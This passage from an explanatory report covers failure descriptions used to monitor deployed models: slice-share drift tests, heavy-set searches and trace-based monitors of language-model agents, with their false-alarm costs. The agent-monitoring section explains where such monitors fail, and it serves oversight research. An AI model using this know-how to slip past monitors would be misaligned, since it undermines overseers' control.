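
Some ability at the task also seems to help people learn where a model fails. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han et al., 2026) found that users became better at judging a translation system with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language. They relied mainly on visible signs of trouble, so they would probably miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. Seeing a transcript of the original speech helped.

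Experts may already know some of a model's weaknesses. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on predictions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible, and the models' own ratings were a worse guide to their accuracy. Experts could therefore use their own sense of difficulty to judge roughly where a model will fail, without any training. Training experts would be more useful for failures they don't expect, such as simple questions that the model gets wrong. However, the ratings show a trend over many questions, so an expert can't use them to decide which single prediction to reject.

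Other people know how to do the task alone but use the model out of habit or to save time. *Offloading Score* (2026) reports this in four of seven survey responses from a group of possibly overreliant users. Some later found that they hadn't checked whether the tool had done what they wanted. Teaching these users more failure patterns may change little, and making them check the result would probably help more. In another group, five users turned to the tool for things they didn't know how to do. If an overseer tells them not to use it for some kind of task, they need an alternative, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a colleague who knows the subject.

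## Using descriptions to monitor a deployed model

A lender that scores a loan application today may not learn for years whether the borrower repays, so it can't track the model's error rate from week to week. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, and that teams watch for changes in the inputs or outputs instead. Many such changes are harmless. The model may do just as well if more applicants live in the north of the country, but it will probably make more mistakes if more of them fit a description of cases that it often gets wrong.

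### Counting the cases that fit

*Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test that doesn't need correct answers for the new cases. The test takes the weak slices that FreaAI finds in labelled test data and records the share of cases each one covers. It then applies the rules that define those slices to incoming cases and checks whether the shares have grown.

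The expected error rate follows from the share:

expected error rate = share that fits × region error rate + (1 − share) × error rate elsewhere

In the 1,000-case example, the narrow rule fits 3.7% of cases. The model gets 35.1% of those wrong and 3.8% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 5.0%. If the share of cases that fit the rule grows to 10% and both error rates stay the same, the expected overall error rate rises to 7.0%. Each additional percentage point of cases that fit the rule adds about 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

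The share also varies by chance, so Ackerman and colleagues use a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

z = (new share − old share) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of old and new cases, and p is the share of all these cases that fit the rule. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases, testing the narrow rule alone raises an alarm at the 5% level if at least 53 new cases fit it, compared with 37 old ones. For many slices, the researchers use the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value among K slices to be below 5% / K. With 200 slices, at least 73 new cases would have to fit the narrow rule, so monitoring with a shorter list of descriptions can detect smaller changes.

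With a lot of data, the test has the opposite problem. If a company compares two months with a million cases each, an increase from 3.7% to 3.8% is highly significant, although it adds only 0.03 percentage points to the expected error rate. An overseer should set the alarm threshold in expected errors and use the p-value only to rule out chance.

The researchers tried the method on census records, frog calls and mammograms. For the mammograms, the rules used facts about the patient and the imaging machine instead of the pixels. The researchers split each dataset in half 50 times, searched one half for slices, and changed the other half by drawing more of the cases that the model had got wrong. The test detected large increases in errors, but it needed a much larger change on the frog data than on the others, probably because the model's error rate there started at only 1.9%. Doubling the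 odds of an error raises that rate to 3.7%, while on the census data it raises the rate from 15% to 26%.

The conditions of this experiment favor the method. The extra errors were copies of errors already in the data, so they were of the kinds the slices describe, but real changes may bring errors of a different kind. The slices also covered about 94% of the errors in the half of the data used to find the slices, far more than a short list would.

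### What the count misses

The first row of the table shows the lender's model at launch, and the other four show what could happen to it afterwards. All the numbers except the starting point are invented.

| Change | Share that fits the rule | Actual error rate | Does the count raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 5.0% | No |
| More cases fit the rule | 10% | 7.0% | Yes |
| The region error rate doubles | 3.7% | 6.3% | No |
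| A new kind of case makes up 5% of the total, with 40% errors | 3.5% | 6.8% | No |
| More cases fit, but the region error rate falls to 10% | 10% | 4.5% | Yes, wrongly |

In the third row, the applicants look the same as before, but the connection between their data and the right answer has changed. Researchers call this concept drift, and counting inputs cannot detect it. In the fourth row, the share even falls slightly, because the new cases fit no known description. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) treats growing slices as a sign of changing accuracy only "assuming stability of the slice rules".

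Overlap between slices can also mislead. If the same errors used to fall into five slices and now fall into two, other slices can grow while the total number of errors falls. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare when there are many slices.

An overseer who already defers the cases that fit a description can detect the changes in the third and fifth rows with little extra work. Reviewers decide those cases anyway, so the company can compare their answers with the model's. The resulting estimate of the region's error rate is only as accurate as the reviewers' answers, but it should reveal a large change. Finding the new kind of case requires a different method.

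### Searching for regions that have changed

Malioutov, Dash and Wei (2023), in *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics*, search for the region where something has changed the most. They give every case a weight and look for a short rule, such as "age 20 to 40 and blood pressure at least 120", whose cases have the highest total weight. The choice of weights determines what the search finds:

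- To find concentrated errors, the weight is the distance between the model's output and the correct answer.
- To compare two versions of a model, it is the difference between their outputs for the same case.
- To find a kind of case that has become more common, each of the N₁ old cases has a weight of −1/N₁ and each of the N₂ new cases a weight of 1/N₂.

Only the error search needs correct answers. In the search for cases that have become more common, a region's total weight is the growth in its share. The narrow rule covers 37 of 1,000 old cases and 100 of 1,000 new ones, so its weight would be 0.063. The new kind of case in the table could reach a weight of 0.05 even though nobody had described it, if the recorded features set it apart. The search can't show whether the model does badly on those cases, so somebody still has to label a sample of them.

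The method subtracts a small penalty from each case's weight. Without the penalty, a search for errors would return the whole dataset, because adding cases can never lower the total. Suppose ten applicants are sorted by age, and the model is wrong about the third, sixth, seventh and ninth. With a penalty of 0.4, each error counts 0.6 and each right answer −0.4. The program adds these values in order, resetting the running total to zero whenever it would become negative. The total resets at the fifth applicant and reaches its highest value, 1.4, at the ninth. The age range with the highest total therefore runs from the sixth to the ninth applicant and contains three errors in four cases. A higher penalty gives smaller regions.

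For rules with several features, the program adds the condition that increases the weight most, then adjusts the earlier limits. This shortcut doesn't always find the best rule, but it handles millions of cases. On small simulated datasets, its regions had on average 8% less weight than the best possible ones. The heaviest leaf of an ordinary decision tree had 21% less, probably because the tree is built to predict all the weights rather than to find one heavy region.

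In one example, Malioutov and colleagues trained one model on data from Massachusetts and another on data from Texas to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They then compared the two models on new data from Texas. The predicted probabilities differed by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but by 17.2 points for the 13.7% of people who had no bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week for certain kinds of employer. The difference alone doesn't show which model is right, so a company that wanted to use the Massachusetts model in Texas would do well to label cases from this group first.

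A search over so many rules will always find some heavy region. The researchers therefore shuffle the weights among the cases, repeat the search many times and compare the results. They also correct for the tendency of similar cases to have similar errors, which makes a thousand of them weaker evidence than a thousand independent cases. On electricity data, this correction reduced a region's t-statistic (its distance from chance) from 32.7 to 9.9. The region still stood out, because 99% of the searches on shuffled weights gave t-statistics below 6.

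Heavy sets may help less with routine updates. Malioutov and colleagues expect two powerful models trained on the same data to differ in scattered cases that no simple rule describes. So even if a search for heavy sets finds nothing after an update, the new version may still do worse on many individual cases.

### Rules for an agent's behavior

A language model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as searching files, editing them and running tests. An overseer can therefore describe a failure by what the agent does during a run, for example "keeps switching between editing and searching", and stop a run early when it fits the description.

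*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules from records of earlier runs. A program assigns each step to an activity and draws a map with one state per activity and an arrow wherever one activity followed another. On twelve public datasets, the maps had between 7 and 43 states. The program then follows a new run on the map and measures its cycle rate, which shows how much the agent is looping.

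The researchers tested this on SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, which failed in 84.3% of its runs. They tried several thresholds for the cycle rate and also combined a threshold with a rule about the number of different states. The table scales their results to 1,000 runs, of which 843 fail and 157 succeed.

| Monitor | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
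|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 843 | 157 | 84.3% | 100% | 0.914 |
| Cycle rate and number of states | 805 | 132 | 85.9% | 95.5% | 0.904 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 718 | 113 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 0.858 |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 11.3% | 0.203 |

Flagging every run would score a higher F1 than the combined monitor's 0.904, because most runs fail. The monitor's lift, which is its precision divided by the share of all runs that fail, is 85.9 / 84.3, or 1.02, so a flagged run is only 2% more likely to fail than the average run. The monitor would also interrupt 132 of the 157 successful runs. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the same method had a lower F1 of 0.776 but a higher lift of 1.27, which makes it more useful there.

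Cho and colleagues suggest alerting a person at the 0.750 threshold and automatically resetting the agent at 0.957. At 0.750, the rule would flag about seven in ten successful runs, so a person would have little reason to act on an alert. The 0.957 threshold is more convincing, although it misses almost nine in ten failures. Its precision was also estimated from only about 38 flagged runs in the test data, so the true precision could be as low as about 91%.

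The description doesn't apply to every kind of work. In SWE-agent, failed runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in a test with websites, the successful runs contained more, perhaps because the agent had to explore. Even in SWE-agent, more than half of the failures were short runs in which the agent gave up early and submitted a wrong solution, so a rule that flags extreme looping will miss most failures.

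Such monitors may also detect that a task is hard rather than that a run is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but within either task it does no better than guessing. In their data, early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task, while stopping runs early saved resources only once the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

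The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção (2026) argue in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a hard task calls for stopping or asking a person, a weak model for switching to a stronger one, and a bad run for trying again. They found that a score based only on how often other models failed a task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agent's steps reached about 0.62. Once the difficulty and the model were known, adding the steps gave no measurable improvement.

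Agents sometimes fail a task that they would pass on another attempt. In Shi and Assunção's study of repeated attempts by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in results was between runs of the same model on the same task. But existing monitors can't identify which failures a second attempt would fix. For now, a description of hard tasks, applied before a run starts, will probably help an overseer of coding agents more than a description of the agent's behavior.

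### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm can come too late to help, and acting on a false one can ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation's complete state at regular points, then went back and tried different actions from each one, producing 128,340 alternative endings for 1,562 attempts at moving objects. They compared continuing as before with a short recovery routine, in which the robot pauses, lets go of the object if necessary and backs away. They used the records to calculate what a third option, stopping and starting again, would have required.

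The cost of one reset is 1, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. An alarm that triggers a reset pays off only if the share of successful attempts it interrupts stays below

failures per success × share of failures caught × time saved per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had stopped making progress. On the harder tasks, one of the two robot models failed in 13.7% of attempts, or 0.159 times for each success. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out, which saved the time of 0.09 resets per failure caught. Each false alarm lost the time of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and try again, and might then fail. The monitor therefore saves time overall only if it interrupts less than about 1% of the attempts that would have succeeded (0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24).

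The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would save about 11 resets' worth of time on failures and waste about 78 on false alarms. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the start would lose time overall if it interrupted more than 2% to 3% of successful attempts.

In the main conditions, none of the four families of monitors showed a lower cost than never intervening. When the researchers chose the alarm thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and action raised no alarms on new data. Yet the same monitors had mostly scored better than chance on standard measures of detection and timing.

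This result depends on how often attempts fail. When failures are more common, there are more to catch and fewer successes to interrupt. With 34% failures and everything else unchanged, the limit for this monitor would rise from 1% to about 2.4%. It would not rise further because the new attempt after a false alarm would also fail more often. In tests with deliberately weakened robots, one family did do better than never intervening in three of six evaluations, with the largest gain where 34% of attempts failed.

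The action an alarm triggers also matters. When alarms triggered the recovery routine, the extra cost was between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset, but the result was still not clearly better than doing nothing. For one robot model, 33 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which the recovery routine would probably have led to success, compared with 14 for continuing. But the routine made success less likely for the weakened robots, so an overseer has to test each action on the model it will be used with.

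Monitoring can still be worthwhile where failures do harm. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, so catching one saved only time. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate would then be about 11%, so the same monitor, at 7.25%, would be worth using.

Studies of language-model agents also suggest that predicting failure accurately is not enough to prevent it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that even perfect prediction would raise success by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent has its own drawbacks. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict how much an intervention would help instead of how likely the agent was to fail. This reduced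 the loss relative to the best possible decisions from 0.51 to 0.09 in simulated household tasks, but the gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small.

### Keeping descriptions up to date

A company that relies on failure descriptions should give each one an owner, who can change or withdraw it. The owner records the exact wording, the guide for deciding which cases fit, the model version, the region error rate and the date of the last test. For the narrow rule in the 1,000-case example, the plan could look like this:

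| What the owner checks | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that fit | Above 7%, which implies an expected error rate above 6% | Label a sample inside and outside the region |
| Region error rate, from reviewed cases | No longer clearly above the reviewers' own error rate | Stop deferring these cases |
| Error rate in a random audit of unflagged cases | Clearly above 3.8% | Search for new descriptions |
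| Model version | Any update | Retest on fresh cases before relying on the description |
| Date of the last test | Older than six months | Retest, even if nothing seems to have changed |

Only the random audit can find a kind of failure nobody has described. The new kind of case in the earlier table would raise the error rate among unflagged cases from 3.8% to 5.7%, and a company would need to audit about 750 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 100 cases a week, that takes almost two months. Where a missed failure could do serious harm, the company should audit more cases or look for new regions with heavy sets alongside the audit.

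Retesting after an update can reveal a new weakness that no description covers, or show that the update fixed an old one. Suppose the model now gets only 4% of the cases under the narrow rule wrong. If the company kept that rule, it would still send 37 of every 1,000 cases to a reviewer to find one or two errors. Users who learned the old description would also distrust the model for no reason, so the owner has to tell them when a description no longer applies.

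The response should also depend on how much harm a failure does. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four severity levels adapted from a military safety standard. The most serious failures halt the automated process, the next level requires human review before anyone uses the result, the third leads to occasional sampling, and software handles the rest. In 220 runs of an auditing system on artificial documents, these rules sent a manageable 243 findings to people and 10,210 to routine tracking. However, the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts worked together hid the difference. Most of the researchers work for a company in this field, and they report no data from real use.

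When new cases contradict a description, the owner may want to correct it instead of withdrawing it. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, tested a way to do this for rules about when a simulated car stays in its lane. One rule gave the wrong verdict in 27 of 198 runs. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each contradiction, find the smallest change to the conditions that makes the outcome agree with the rule, and run the simulation again to confirm it.
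2. Give these pairs to a language model and ask for a small correction, using only permitted variables and operators.
3. Accept the new rule only if it reduces the number of wrong verdicts, doesn't conflict with other rules and leaves those that were right unchanged.

All eight language models in the test reduced the wrong verdicts from 27 to zero, but on the same 198 runs they had used to correct the rule. Some corrections, such as replacing "above 0" with "between 0 and 8", had no justification in the data or the car's intended conditions of use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received full marks for its explanation, but only 0.2 out of 1 for the validity of its rule and 0 for keeping the change small, so a convincing explanation isn't enough reason for an owner to accept a revised description.

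Failure descriptions also need a different standard for what counts as a contradiction. The lane rules predict the outcome of every run they apply to, so one wrong verdict contradicts them. The narrow rule predicts that the model will be wrong about one time in three, so two right answers out of three are consistent with it. An owner who kept adjusting the rule until it excluded every right answer would be fitting it to chance variation. It makes more sense to revise the description only when the error rate over many cases has changed, and then to retest it on fresh cases.

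None of these studies reports a company that monitors a live model with failure descriptions. Ackerman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their code was part of a product under development, and the work on agents and robots used recorded or simulated runs. Waymo did use a failure description when it restricted its vehicles around flooded roads, but it acted after an incident, not after a change in a monitored share. A company that wants to try this could first run the monitor for a few months without acting on its alarms. It could then measure the false-alarm rate and calculate whether acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile.
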